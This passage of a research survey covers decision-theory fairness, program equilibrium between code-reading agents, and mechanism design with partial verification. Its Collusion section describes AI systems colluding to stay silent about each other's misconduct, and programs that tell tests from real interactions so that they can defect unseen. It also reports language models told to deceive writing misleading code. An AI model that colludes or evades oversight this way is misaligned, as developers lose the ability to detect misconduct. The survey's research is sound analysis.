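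This reply makes the criterion clearer, but it doesn't show that taking the bomb is rational. MacAskill points out that functional decision theorists mostly seem to ask which decision procedure earns the most over an agent's life, whereas causal and evidential decision theory judge individual acts. The best procedure also depends on the world. If people burned functional decision theorists at the stake, parents would want their children to follow some other theory. Yudkowsky and Soares would call that world unfair, but MacAskill objects that they never properly define the class of fair problems or explain why it is the one that matters.

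Schwarz also offers a case where followers of functional decision theory seem to do worse even though nobody punishes them for following it. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, he probably wouldn't exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. So under the theory, he should have children. A causal decision theorist in his position would not have children and would have a better life.

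One commenter replied that the story is inconsistent if father and son are certain to choose alike, because the same reasoning then applies to every earlier generation. Schwarz answered that the choices only need to be likely to match. The example seems to count against functional decision theory if we compare people who already exist. The theory's defenders would have to include the chance of being born in the payoff.

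### Is there a sharp line between policy and algorithm?

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a problem case for their definition. Someone has a copy of Fiona, a functional decision theorist, and punishes anyone who takes the same action as the copy. Fiona always loses, while agents who follow other theories might win. If the copy always goes left, the rule just punishes going left, which is an ordinary payoff on the action, yet the game seems rigged against Fiona. They suggest comparing her result with a rival's result against a copy of himself, but they don't know how to construct such counterparts in general.

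It is also possible to single out an algorithm without looking inside the agent. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is pleasant and harmless. The standard versions of the three theories can be told apart by their answers to two problems:

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Take both boxes | Smoke |
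| Evidential | Take one box | Don't smoke |
| Functional | Take one box | Smoke |

A payer could reward only agents that would take one box and smoke. Of these three theories, only the functional one would get paid, even though the payoff depends only on the agent's policy. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude some payoffs of this kind by considering only behaviour "in the dilemma at hand". They think it is unfair to punish an agent in one problem for being rational in another.

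This test is therefore stricter than a ban on implementation-dependent payoffs, and applying it requires a way to decide where one problem ends and the next begins. For example, on turns without a button, the Tempting Button environment rewards the agent according to what it would have done if there had been one. This is unfair if each turn is a separate problem, but fair if the whole sequence is a single problem.

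MacAskill doubts there is always a fact about which algorithm something runs. In one example, a foreign calculator shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means the same thing there as here, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each answer. But if people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, the two calculators could be running the same algorithm. MacAskill thinks only our interpretation of the symbols can decide between these descriptions.

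This is a serious difficulty for functional decision theory, whose advice depends on whether the predictor has computed the agent's own function. It matters less for the fairness test, which checks whether two agents with the same policy get the same payoff. To apply the test, we have to agree on what counts as the same action, such as taking one box, but we don't have to identify the algorithm either agent runs.

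How the predictor predicts matters more. MacAskill imagines one that goes by nationality, because Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. A Scot who would take both boxes still gets the million, and an English one-boxer gets nothing. This predictor may usually be right, but it pays people for being Scottish, so the payoff isn't fair even though it is meant to reward one-boxing.

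### A prize for an intention

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a payoff that depends on a state of mind. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner checks your intention, and the money arrives in the morning. You are then free not to drink the toxin.

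You can't win by planning to form the intention, collect the money and then change your mind, because if that is your plan, you don't intend to drink the toxin. The contract forbids giving yourself some other reason to drink it, such as by signing away all your money if you don't. It also forbids hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the relevant facts. You also can't rely on the scanner working like Newcomb's predictor, so that only people who go on to drink win the prize. Kavka makes you the first person to receive the offer, or stipulates that past winners drank less often than past losers.

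Kavka's explanation is that an intention is a disposition to act, based on reasons for acting. You have an excellent reason to intend to drink the toxin, but by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink it and a good reason not to. Intentions are like beliefs in that we can't form one just because it would be profitable to have it.

The offer also fails the fairness test. Two people might both leave the toxin untouched, though one sincerely intended, at midnight, to drink it and then changed their mind in the morning, while the other never intended to. Both behave the same way, but only the first gets a million dollars.

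A related puzzle comes up in the theory of value. Many philosophers have held that something is valuable if there are reasons to admire, desire or otherwise favour it. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2004), in *The Strike of the Demon*, discuss a counterexample from Roger Crisp in which a demon will inflict severe pain on you unless you prefer a saucer of mud. You then have a strong reason to prefer the mud, but the mud is no more valuable than before. They call this the wrong kind of reason. They also discuss an example from Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, in which a rich and touchy friend will become less generous if he suspects you of envy. That is a good reason not to envy him, but it doesn't affect whether his possessions are enviable.

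Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen don't think it helps much to count only reasons that come from the object and ignore those that come from the benefits of having the attitude. The threat comes from the object too, because the mud has the property that a demon will hurt anyone who fails to prefer it. They find it more promising to require that a reason both justify the attitude and be the ground on which the person holds it. The threat doesn't meet this requirement, since someone who prefers the mud for its own sake doesn't prefer it because of the threat. But this proposal fails in some special cases, and they are unsure whether the problem has a solution.

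Even without a general solution, the distinction clarifies the dispute about fairness. A prize for following alphabetical decision theory is a reason to become someone who follows it, but it is not evidence that the theory gives good advice. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers think the million is a reason to take one box, while two-boxers think it is only a reason to have been the sort of person who would. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, a causal decision theorist would bind herself to taking one box if she could do so before the prediction.

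### The benefits of being trustworthy

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, argues that the reasons for having a disposition can also be reasons for acting on it. In his example, two farmers would both do better if they helped each other harvest. The first farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later. Once the first farmer has received help, returning it would only leave him worse off, because he is about to sell up and retire to Florida and doesn't care about his neighbour. He is a poor liar and his neighbour is a good judge of sincerity, so he can get help only by sincerely assuring his neighbour that he will return it. But he can't sincerely promise to do something that he expects to have better reason not to do, so both farmers harvest alone.

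Gauthier concludes that the farmer is wrong about his reasons. The farmer should compare the whole courses of action open to him, rather than ask which act will be best when the time comes. He can't choose to give a sincere assurance and then break it, because being sincere means intending to keep it. The best course available is to give the assurance and honour it, and this gives him a reason to help. Gauthier says the farmer can't accept this now and weigh his reasons differently after the harvest, because if he foresees the change, his assurance isn't sincere.

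The farmer gains from being trustworthy only if other people can tell. Suppose he gains 3 from receiving help and loses 1 by returning it. If neighbours recognise a trustworthy farmer with probability p, he can expect 2p. If they mistake an untrustworthy farmer for a trustworthy one with probability q, that farmer can expect 3q. With p at 0.9, a trustworthy farmer does better as long as q is below 0.6, but a farmer who lies well enough to push q above 0.6 would do better by remaining untrustworthy.

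Gauthier had made a similar argument in the book *Morals by Agreement*. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* outlines it as follows. It is rational to acquire a disposition to cooperate with others who share it, because this gives the best results, and once you have the disposition it is rational to act on it. Critics can accept that acquiring the disposition is rational but deny that acting on it is. Parfit (2001) argues against Gauthier's view in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, and the phrase "rational irrationality" describes the alternative, that it may be rational to become someone who will act irrationally. MacAskill similarly suggests that we can assess people and acts separately, so that the right sort of person cooperates in prisoner's dilemmas even though defecting is the right act.

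The toxin puzzle makes the second step harder to accept. If it is rational to return help because it was rational to intend to, then it seems rational to drink the toxin for the same reason, even though the money has already been paid. Levy's *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* rejects this argument, arguing that an intention can be rational without making the act rational.

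The neighbour still differs from the billionaire, because she wants help with her harvest and uses the farmer's sincerity to predict whether she will get it. The billionaire wants only the intention to drink the toxin and pays the same whether or not anyone drinks it. If the neighbour judges the farmer's sincerity accurately, her own help is a fair payoff, because it depends on what the farmer would do.

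An agent might also become trustworthy by caring about different things. Schwarz points out that a causal decision theorist who cares about her twin will cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, and that one with enough pride will refuse to pay a blackmailer. A farmer who cared about his neighbour could give a sincere assurance without adopting a new theory of rationality.

### Scoring agents and shaping them

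Fairness matters when we use a payoff to compare how well agents make decisions. If the payoff depends on which algorithm they run, an agent may win only because it runs the favoured one. A penalty from a probe has the same drawback, since it can give different payoffs to two agents that would make all the same choices.

A trainer may want to change how an agent decides, whether or not the reward measures how good that way of deciding is. Similarly, the demon's threats can't make mud valuable, but the demon could still want people to prefer mud. Kavka's player can't earn the money because people can't adopt an intention just because they'd be paid for it, and the contract rules out hiring a hypnotist to implant one. Reinforcement learning is more like the hypnotist, because it changes the agent's weights without the agent needing a reason to accept the change.

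A payoff given only to agents that run a particular algorithm would be useless for ranking decision theories, but it could be a sensible way to select agents that run that algorithm. Whether a trainer may use such a payoff depends partly on whether training on it produces the disposition the trainer wants.

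## What can agents achieve when they can read each other's code?

Gauthier's farmer gets help only if his neighbour can see that he will return it. A computer program can offer better evidence of what it will do than a person's appearance can, because its owner can publish the code. In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Every program receives the other programs' source code as input and outputs an action, and the players get the payoffs for those actions. A program equilibrium is a choice of programs such that no player gains by submitting a different one. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, but R. Preston McAfee (1984), J. V. Howard (1988) and Ariel Rubinstein (1998) had already studied such games.

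The usual example is a prisoner's dilemma that the players face only once. Each player's payoffs are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so in the ordinary game both defect and get 1.

### Cooperating with copies

All four researchers described the same solution, a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 3. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching.

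Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, since nothing earns more than 1 against a program that always defects. There are many other equilibria, which Tennenholtz characterized in a folk theorem. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) states the theorem this way: players can get a given set of expected payoffs in a program equilibrium if and only if some choice of independent (possibly random) actions produces those payoffs and gives each player at least its minimax value. The minimax value is what a player can still get when the others do their best to hold it down, which is 1 here.

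Some of these equilibria are quite unfair. Suppose each program defects unless the opponent's code is the agreed one. If both codes match, the first program always cooperates and the second cooperates half the time, so the first player gets 1.5 on average and the second gets 4. The first player can't do better by changing its program, because the second would then defect and leave it with 1 or less.

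Cooperating only with identical code is also fragile. If two teams each write a CliqueBot and one names a variable differently, the two programs will defect against each other, even though they follow the same rule. CliqueBot makes its opponent's payoff depend on how the opponent's code is written, which helps neither player. A player could add a list of other acceptable programs, but someone would have to work out in advance which programs belong on it.

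The player wants to know how the opponent will act. The obvious way to find out is to run the opponent's program, but if both programs do this, each simulation starts another and neither program ever finishes.

### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues avoid the endless simulation by having the program look for a proof. Their FairBot cooperates if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. (Logicians can encode statements about programs as statements about numbers, so these axioms can be used to prove what a program will do.) As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects, so no opponent can get more than 3 against it.

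FairBot's behavior against another FairBot is less clear. Each cooperates if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, determines which one occurs. Under the theorem, if the axioms prove □P → P, where □P means "there is a proof of P", then they also prove P.

Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

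1. By the definition of FairBot, □A → B and □B → A.
2. So if there are proofs of both A and B, then A and B are both true.
3. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can get a proof of each part, so □(A and B) implies □A and □B.
4. Putting these together, □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove "A and B".

So the proofs exist, and both programs find them and cooperate. A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs, but Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that the result still holds if each program only checks proofs up to some sufficiently large length.

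The argument depends only on what the programs do, so FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, and gets 3 when it could have got 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues propose PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. For this second proof, PrudentBot assumes that the ordinary axioms are consistent. Otherwise it couldn't prove that FairBot's search for a proof fails, because anything can be proved from inconsistent axioms. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against unconditional cooperators.

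The main practical difficulty is that proofs about a large neural network may be hard or impossible to find, as Cooper and colleagues point out. A network could cooperate reliably and FairBot could still defect against it, because FairBot can't prove that the network will cooperate. So the payoff still depends partly on how the agent is implemented.

### Cooperation by simulation

Oesterheld proposed another way to avoid the endless simulation in 2019, which is to give it a chance of stopping at every step. The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates outright with probability ε. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program against itself and copies what the opponent does. When two of these programs meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first again, and so on. With probability 1, some program in the chain eventually cooperates outright, so every program above it cooperates too.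 With ε = 0.1, the chain is ten programs long on average.

An unconditional defector gets 5 when the bot cooperates outright and 1 when it simulates:

5ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε

This is less than the 3 from cooperating as long as ε is below one half. But with these payoffs, one half is not low enough to deter an opponent that randomises. If the opponent cooperates with probability p, the bot cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, and the opponent's expected payoff works out to

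1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)p − (1 − ε)p²

With ε = 0.4, an opponent that cooperates five sixths of the time gets about 3.02. Cooperating with certainty is the best response only if ε is at most one third. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a payoff of 4 rather than 5 for a lone defector. With that payoff, randomising brings no extra advantage, and the limit on ε is two thirds whether or not the opponent randomises.

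The ε-grounded bot only has to run its opponent's code, not understand it, so it also works on programs that are hard to interpret. It treats programs with the same behaviour alike.

### Different programs and more players

Oesterheld proves that FairBot, which uses proofs, and the ε-grounded bot, which uses simulation, cooperate with each other, unlike the two incompatible CliqueBots. If FairBot can prove that the ε-grounded bot will cooperate, FairBot cooperates. The ε-grounded bot then cooperates too, because it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot. So a proof that the ε-grounded bot cooperates would make it cooperate, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

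The ε-grounded bot sometimes cooperates even with an unconditional defector, so PrudentBot must be modified slightly to accept opponents that defect against unconditional defectors with probability at least θ, where θ ≤ 1 − ε. With that change, all the proof-based and simulation-based programs Oesterheld considers cooperate with each other, but CliqueBot cooperates with none of them.

CupodBot also searches for proofs, but it cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. What happens when it meets a FairBot was an open problem until November 2026, when *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solved it for a specific proof system. CupodBot's code is FairBot's code with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped. In this proof system, making the same swap throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the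 same length. One program's search therefore succeeds exactly when the other's does, so the two take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot must defect and CupodBot must cooperate. With the payoffs above, FairBot gets 5 and CupodBot gets 0.

Duclaux and colleagues also formalized their framework in the proof-checking language Lean. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines. The outcomes of some match-ups are still unknown. Whether a program cooperates can depend on whether it can prove that another program's search will fail, and nobody knows how long such proofs have to be.

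Simulation can fail with three or more players. If each program simulates two others with probability 1 − ε, every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, so for small ε the expected number of simulations grows exponentially. Simulating just one randomly chosen opponent doesn't always work either. Cooper and colleagues give a game in which player 1 can punish either player 2 or player 3. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection, player 1 can't tell whether player 2 defected first or is only punishing player 3.

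Their solution gives all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many rounds of an imaginary repeated game have already taken place. Each program simulates every program, including itself, at the earlier rounds, and then responds to that history. The simulations always stop because each one starts from an earlier round. These programs can reach any feasible payoffs that give each player more than its minimax value. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, simulation can't reach all the payoffs the folk theorem allows.

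### Seeing only how alike you are

Agents usually know much less about each other than their full source code. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that observe only a single number measuring how different their policies are.

In their simplest example, a lone defector gets 4 and the other payoffs are as before. Each player chooses a threshold, and its agent cooperates if the difference it observes is no higher than that. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate. If one player then lowers its threshold by 0.1, the gap becomes 0.1, so its own agent defects 20% of the time and the other agent defects 10% of the time. In this game, defecting adds 1 to a player's own payoff and takes 3 from the other's. On average, the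 player gains 0.2 from its own agent's defections and loses 0.3 from the other agent's, so it does better to keep its threshold at 1.

They prove that with a suitable measure of difference, a single number can support any outcome in which each player gets at least its minimax value. In symmetric games like this one, under more natural assumptions about the measure, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff, which rules out unequal outcomes like the 1.5 and 4 above.

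Learning to cooperate in this way is harder. In one experiment, pairs of neural networks played a more complex prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation pays −1 and mutual defection pays −5, and took turns improving their response to each other. In all 26 runs that started from random networks, they failed to learn to cooperate, and the average payoff was about −5.3. An agent gains nothing by cooperating unless its opponent already favours similar policies, so training doesn't push either network towards cooperation.

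In another 28 runs, they first trained each network to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated networks. The networks cooperated almost fully after this stage but lost some of that cooperation once they trained against each other. Of the 28 pairs, 26 settled on partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all the runs was about −2.8. Adrian Hutter found a similar pattern in 2020 with agents that could read each other's code. Ordinary learners failed to cooperate, while learners that took account of their effect on the opponent's learning succeeded.

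Language models can respond to a similarity score without any special training. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar they were to the other player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Six always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%. Each of these rates comes from only ten samples. Cooperation was much harder to get in a game with more than two players.

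The basis of the score barely mattered, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to random scores. This makes the cooperation easy to exploit, because anyone who can make up a score could get these models to cooperate and then defect against them. A threshold agent is safe from this because the score it receives depends on its opponent's actual policy.

### Language models that write and read strategies

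Most of the programs so far are a few lines long, and researchers worked out by hand how they behave. Reading arbitrary code is much harder. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament where entrants could submit any program and each program received its opponent's source code, the top three finishers ignored the code and played randomly. Weights are even harder to read than code, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) notes one reason, which is that different weights can give the same behaviour. The paper therefore uses programs as policies. A language model reads the other agent's program and repeatedly revises its own in response. The system learned to coordinate in several simple games and in a task where agents gather food on a grid.

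In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well models can read such programs. They collected 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models whether each one would cooperate for ten straight rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. It was still right 84% of the time when every name in the code was replaced with a meaningless string.

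They then had copies of Kimi K2 write programs to play each other, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each match had ten rounds, and between matches each model could read its opponent's last program and rewrite its own. They told some models to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. Only the deceptive models wrote misleading code often, but they didn't do substantially better than their opponents.

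Programs examined their opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models moved to simple strategies like "do what the opponent did last round". The experiment is therefore weak evidence about program equilibrium, because players of a repeated game can reward and punish each other without reading any code, and these programs mostly did so.

Glass's game shows the value of readability more clearly, because a strategy can't learn from earlier moves. Each strategy is a short document in plain English. A language model reads both players' documents and decides whether one player, the dictator, splits a sum of money equally or takes all of it. Every strategy plays both roles against every other strategy and against itself.

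The strategy "share if and only if the recipient would share with me" came first of nine, with a score of 59.1. Always sharing scored 48.1 and always taking scored 40.4. In this game, a recipient gains about five times as much from being shared with as the dictator gives up by sharing. It therefore matters a great deal that other players can recognise a cooperative strategy as cooperative, because its author loses about five times as much when they misread it as when it shares with the wrong player.

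Glass's ranking depends on the judge as well as on the nine strategies in the pool. When two players would each share only if the other would, it is consistent for both to share or for both to take, as with two FairBots. No theorem settles the matter here, and the judge chose sharing. Two other language models agreed with 79 and 78 of its 81 decisions, so those decisions are at least not a quirk of a single model.

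### Collusion

Cooperation between the players isn't always good for everyone else. Suppose a developer rewards two AI systems for reporting each other's misconduct. Each gets 3 if both keep quiet and 1 if both report. If only one reports, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. This is the same prisoner's dilemma, with "keep quiet" in place of "cooperate", and the developer is relying on both systems to defect. If they can read each other's code and both run FairBot, each keeps quiet if it can prove that the other will, so neither reports anything.

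Duclaux and colleagues study how much the systems have to know about each other for this to work. They first prove that information about the other player's program makes no difference if each player can always switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to the other. The possible outcomes (when players don't randomise over programs) are then exactly those of the ordinary game, so in the prisoner's dilemma both defect. They give the example of a player that sees only how the other's program behaves on a set of test inputs. If the program can tell the real interaction from a test, it can defect in the real interaction without the tests revealing anything.

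They then simulated populations of eight programs, including FairBot and CupodBot, in which programs that earned more became more common. They measured transparency, from 0 to 1, as the share of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that its information removes. Each program cooperated only if it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would want to cooperate with. When the required confidence was 80% and the information was about behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48 there was a fully cooperative equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. When the required confidence was 50%, a transparency of 0.14 was enough. When the programs required certainty, they cooperated only under full transparency.

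These thresholds depend on eight hand-picked programs and an assumption about the unresolved match-ups, so the exact numbers won't carry over to real AI systems. But in these simulations, a fairly small increase in what agents know about each other could move a whole population from reporting to staying silent.

A developer can try to prevent this by making transparency one-way, since the developer needs to read both systems but they don't need to read each other. This is harder to arrange when both run on the same model, because each already knows a lot about the other. Models may cooperate even without a measurement of their similarity. Three of the models that Kundu and colleagues tested cooperated at least some of the time when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

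## What can a designer reward when it can only partly verify what an agent is?

A program that reads its opponent's code can, in principle, learn everything about how the opponent will act. Economists usually start from the opposite extreme, where the designer who sets the payoffs can't check anything. In mechanism design, the designer chooses rules that turn agents' reports into outcomes. Each agent has private information, called its type, such as its ability or how much it would pay for a prize. The designer knows how common each type is but not which type a given agent has.

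By the revelation principle, a designer looking for the best rules only has to consider rules under which everyone tells the truth. If some set of rules produces a certain outcome for each type when agents pursue their own interests, the designer can get the same outcomes by asking agents for their types, under rules that make it best to answer honestly. Suppose bidders in an auction do best by bidding half of what the item is worth to them. The auctioneer can instead ask for the full value and enter half of it as the bid. Bidders then have no reason to lie, because the auctioneer already lowers the bid for them.

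But this doesn't help if every type wants the same thing. As Hart, Kremer and Perry point out in *Evidence Games* (2015), almost anyone you ask will say they deserve a raise. If agents can claim to be any type, they will all make whichever claim earns the highest reward, and the designer will learn nothing. To tell them apart, the designer needs claims that only some types can make.

### When only some lies are possible

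Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, gave each type its own set of possible reports. For example, you can pretend to have arrived later than you did, but not earlier. Write M(θ) for the types that type θ can claim to be, which include θ itself. Green and Laffont showed that the revelation principle holds for all possible preferences exactly when these sets satisfy the nested range condition:

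if θ′ is in M(θ), then everything in M(θ′) is also in M(θ)

The condition is that if A can pass as B and B can pass as C, then A can pass as C. Arrival times meet it because anyone who can pass as a two o'clock arrival can also pass as a three o'clock arrival.

The condition fails if agents can make themselves look slightly better than they are, but not much better. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2021) gives an example with three types. Suppose the three types are loan applicants A, B and C, and the lender wants to lend only to B and C.

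| Applicant | Can report | If the lender accepts reports of B or C | If the lender accepts only reports of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A or B | Reports B and gets a loan | Gets no loan |
| B | B or C | Gets a loan | Reports C and gets a loan |
| C | C | Gets a loan | Gets a loan |

No rule under which everyone tells the truth can give the lender what it wants, because if B can get a loan by reporting B, so can A. The lender gets exactly what it wants if it accepts only reports of C, but then B has to misreport as C.

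The auctioneer's trick doesn't work here. The lender could ask B for the truth and then enter a report of C on its behalf, but A can also report B, so the lender would enter C for A too. The nested range condition makes the best rules easier to find, but satisfying it here would leave the lender worse off. The condition would hold if A could pass as C directly, and then no rule could keep A out while lending to B and C.

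Zhang and colleagues prove that finding the best rule is NP-hard without the condition, even if there are only two outcomes and every type prefers the same one. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm solves every case. For cases where the condition holds and all types rank the outcomes the same way, they give a fast algorithm for finding the best rule that doesn't randomise. The algorithm uses the fact that if one type gets some outcome, every type that can imitate it must get something at least as good.

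Whether one type can pass as another may also depend on what the designer asks for. Ball and Kattwinkel (2025), in *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, discuss a case like the lender's in which C can also pass as A. The lender should accept only reports of B if it wants to lend to A and B, and only reports of C if it wants to lend to B and C. B has to prove something different in each case, and A can copy what B does in the first but not the second. Ball and Kattwinkel therefore make the choice of test part of the rules.

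### Evidence that an agent can withhold

Imitation often has limits because some claims need evidence. *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design* (Bull and Watson, 2002) gives the example of a player who may have found a rare coin on an archaeological expedition. He can show or hide the coin if he has it, but no reward can enable him to show a coin he doesn't have. Hard evidence in this sense exists only for some types, and only the agent can decide whether to present it.

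A piece of evidence proves only that the agent is one of the types that could have presented it. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2025), in *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms*, give the example of a house deed, which shows that you have either owned a house or obtained a forged deed. Sometimes an agent can prove that it has an ability but couldn't prove that it lacks one. You can prove that you play the piano by playing a sonata, but if you can't play, nothing you do at the keyboard will prove it, because a pianist could bang on the keys too.

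Evidence is normal if each type has one item that proves as much as everything it could show. This holds when agents can present all their documents at once, which Bull and Watson think is common in practice. Normal evidence satisfies the nested range condition, because if type A can show type B's strongest evidence, then A has all the evidence B has and can pass as any type B can pass as.

This can fail when time is limited. Suppose some pianists play only classical music, some play only blues and some play both, but there is time for just one piece. No single piece proves that a pianist can play both. The designer can find out who does by choosing the style with a coin flip. Say it pays $1 to anyone who claims to play both and then plays the chosen style, and fines them $10 if they fail. A pianist who plays only one style loses $4.50 on average by making this claim, so only those who can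 play both will make it. Ben-Porath and colleagues note that such large fines are unnatural in many settings.

A designer can benefit from verification that only stops an agent from exaggerating. *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (Goel and Hann-Caruthers, 2020) studies a designer who must pick one of two projects, relying on an agent who knows how profitable they are but has its own favourite. If the agent can lie freely and its preferences are unrelated to profit, the designer does no better than chance. If the agent can hide a project's merits but not exaggerate them, the best rule makes one project always available, adds the other if the agent proves that project's profit is at least average, and lets the agent choose. When profits are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this rule gives the designer an expected profit of 0.5625, compared with 0.5 from picking at random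 and 0.667 from always picking the better project.

### Why silence is informative

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that a designer may learn everything without setting rules in advance. Suppose each worker is equally likely to be worth 30, 60 or 90 to an employer that pays workers what it believes they are worth. Each worker can prove their value or say nothing.

If every worker stayed silent, the employer would pay them all 60, so workers worth 90 do better by proving their worth. The employer then expects silent workers to be worth 45 on average, so those worth 60 prove their worth too. Only the workers worth 30 stay silent, and the employer pays them 30. Economists call this unravelling.

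This depends on the wage rising whenever the employer's estimate of a worker's value rises. If the wage is fixed at 50 and the employer only decides whether to hire, it could hire everyone, because the average worker is worth 60. The best workers would then gain nothing by proving their value.

Unravelling also stops if some agents have no evidence. In Hart and colleagues' main example, a professor negotiates with a dean who wants to pay as close as possible to the professor's market value. Half of professors have no evidence and are worth 60 on average. A quarter can prove that they are worth 90, and a quarter have evidence that they are worth only 30. The last group keeps quiet, and the dean can't distinguish them from professors who have nothing to show. He pays all silent professors

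(0.5 · 60 + 0.25 · 30) / 0.75 = 50

Professors without evidence lose 10 because others are hiding bad news.

### Does it help to commit in advance?

The dean could try to do better by announcing a salary for each kind of evidence and sticking to it. To get professors to reveal bad news, he would have to pay them more for it than for silence, but he wants the news only so that he can pay them less. His best policy is therefore the one he would follow without committing, which pays 90 for good evidence and 50 otherwise.

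Hart and colleagues prove that, in a large class of such games, the designer gains nothing by committing to a reward rule in advance. The result requires that every type of agent wants as high a reward as possible and that agents can reveal all or part of their evidence. The designer's payoff must also rise up to some ideal reward and fall beyond it, whatever the designer believes about the agent. In these games, a designer can separate agents with more evidence from agents with less only if those with more deserve a higher reward. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, extend the result to a class of problems with several agents, such as a dean deciding which department may hire someone.

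Commitment can matter a great deal when the designer's payoff has a different shape. An example from the 2025 survey by the same economists has 1,000 types. Type 1000 has no evidence and is twice as common as any other type, while the rest can prove their type. The agent's payoff is the number the designer guesses, and the designer gains only if the guess is exactly right. Without commitment, the designer's best guess after silence is 1000, so everyone stays silent and the designer is right with probability 2/1001. If the designer commits to guessing 0 after silence, every type except 1000 proves its type, and the designer is right with probability 999/1001.

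Commitment also matters when the designer must pay to check a claim. In one model in the survey, the best way to allocate a single prize is to give it to a favoured agent unless someone else reports a value above a threshold. In that case, the designer checks the highest report and, if it is true, gives that agent the prize. Nobody lies under this rule, so the check always confirms the report. Skipping the check would save its cost, but agents who expected the designer to skip it would start to lie.

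### Imperfect tests and costly fakes

Real tests sometimes pass the wrong agent. Ball and Kattwinkel give each test a probability of passing for each type, and they assume that any agent can fail on purpose. If type 1 can pass a test and type 2 can't, the designer can reward type 1 alone by rewarding only agents that pass. Rewarding agents that fail wouldn't single out type 2, because type 1 would then fail deliberately.

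Even an unreliable test lets the designer treat different types of agent differently. Suppose a seller charges 60 to customers who value a product at 60, and wants to charge more to customers who value it at 100. If a high-value customer poses as a low-value one, the seller notices half the time and refuses the sale. Posing then gains the customer 0.5 · (100 − 60) = 20 on average, so the seller can charge high-value customers up to 80 without giving them a reason to pose. The limit would be 60 with no test and 100 with a perfect one.

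In other cases an agent can always fake the evidence, but faking reduces its payoff. For instance, parents might give a false address to get a child into a better school. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2024), in *Score-based mechanisms*, distinguish an agent's natural score from the score it submits, and let the loss from the difference vary. Hard evidence is the special case in which the loss from faking is infinite. When the loss is finite, the designer sometimes does best by asking agents to submit false scores, much as the lender needed B to report C.

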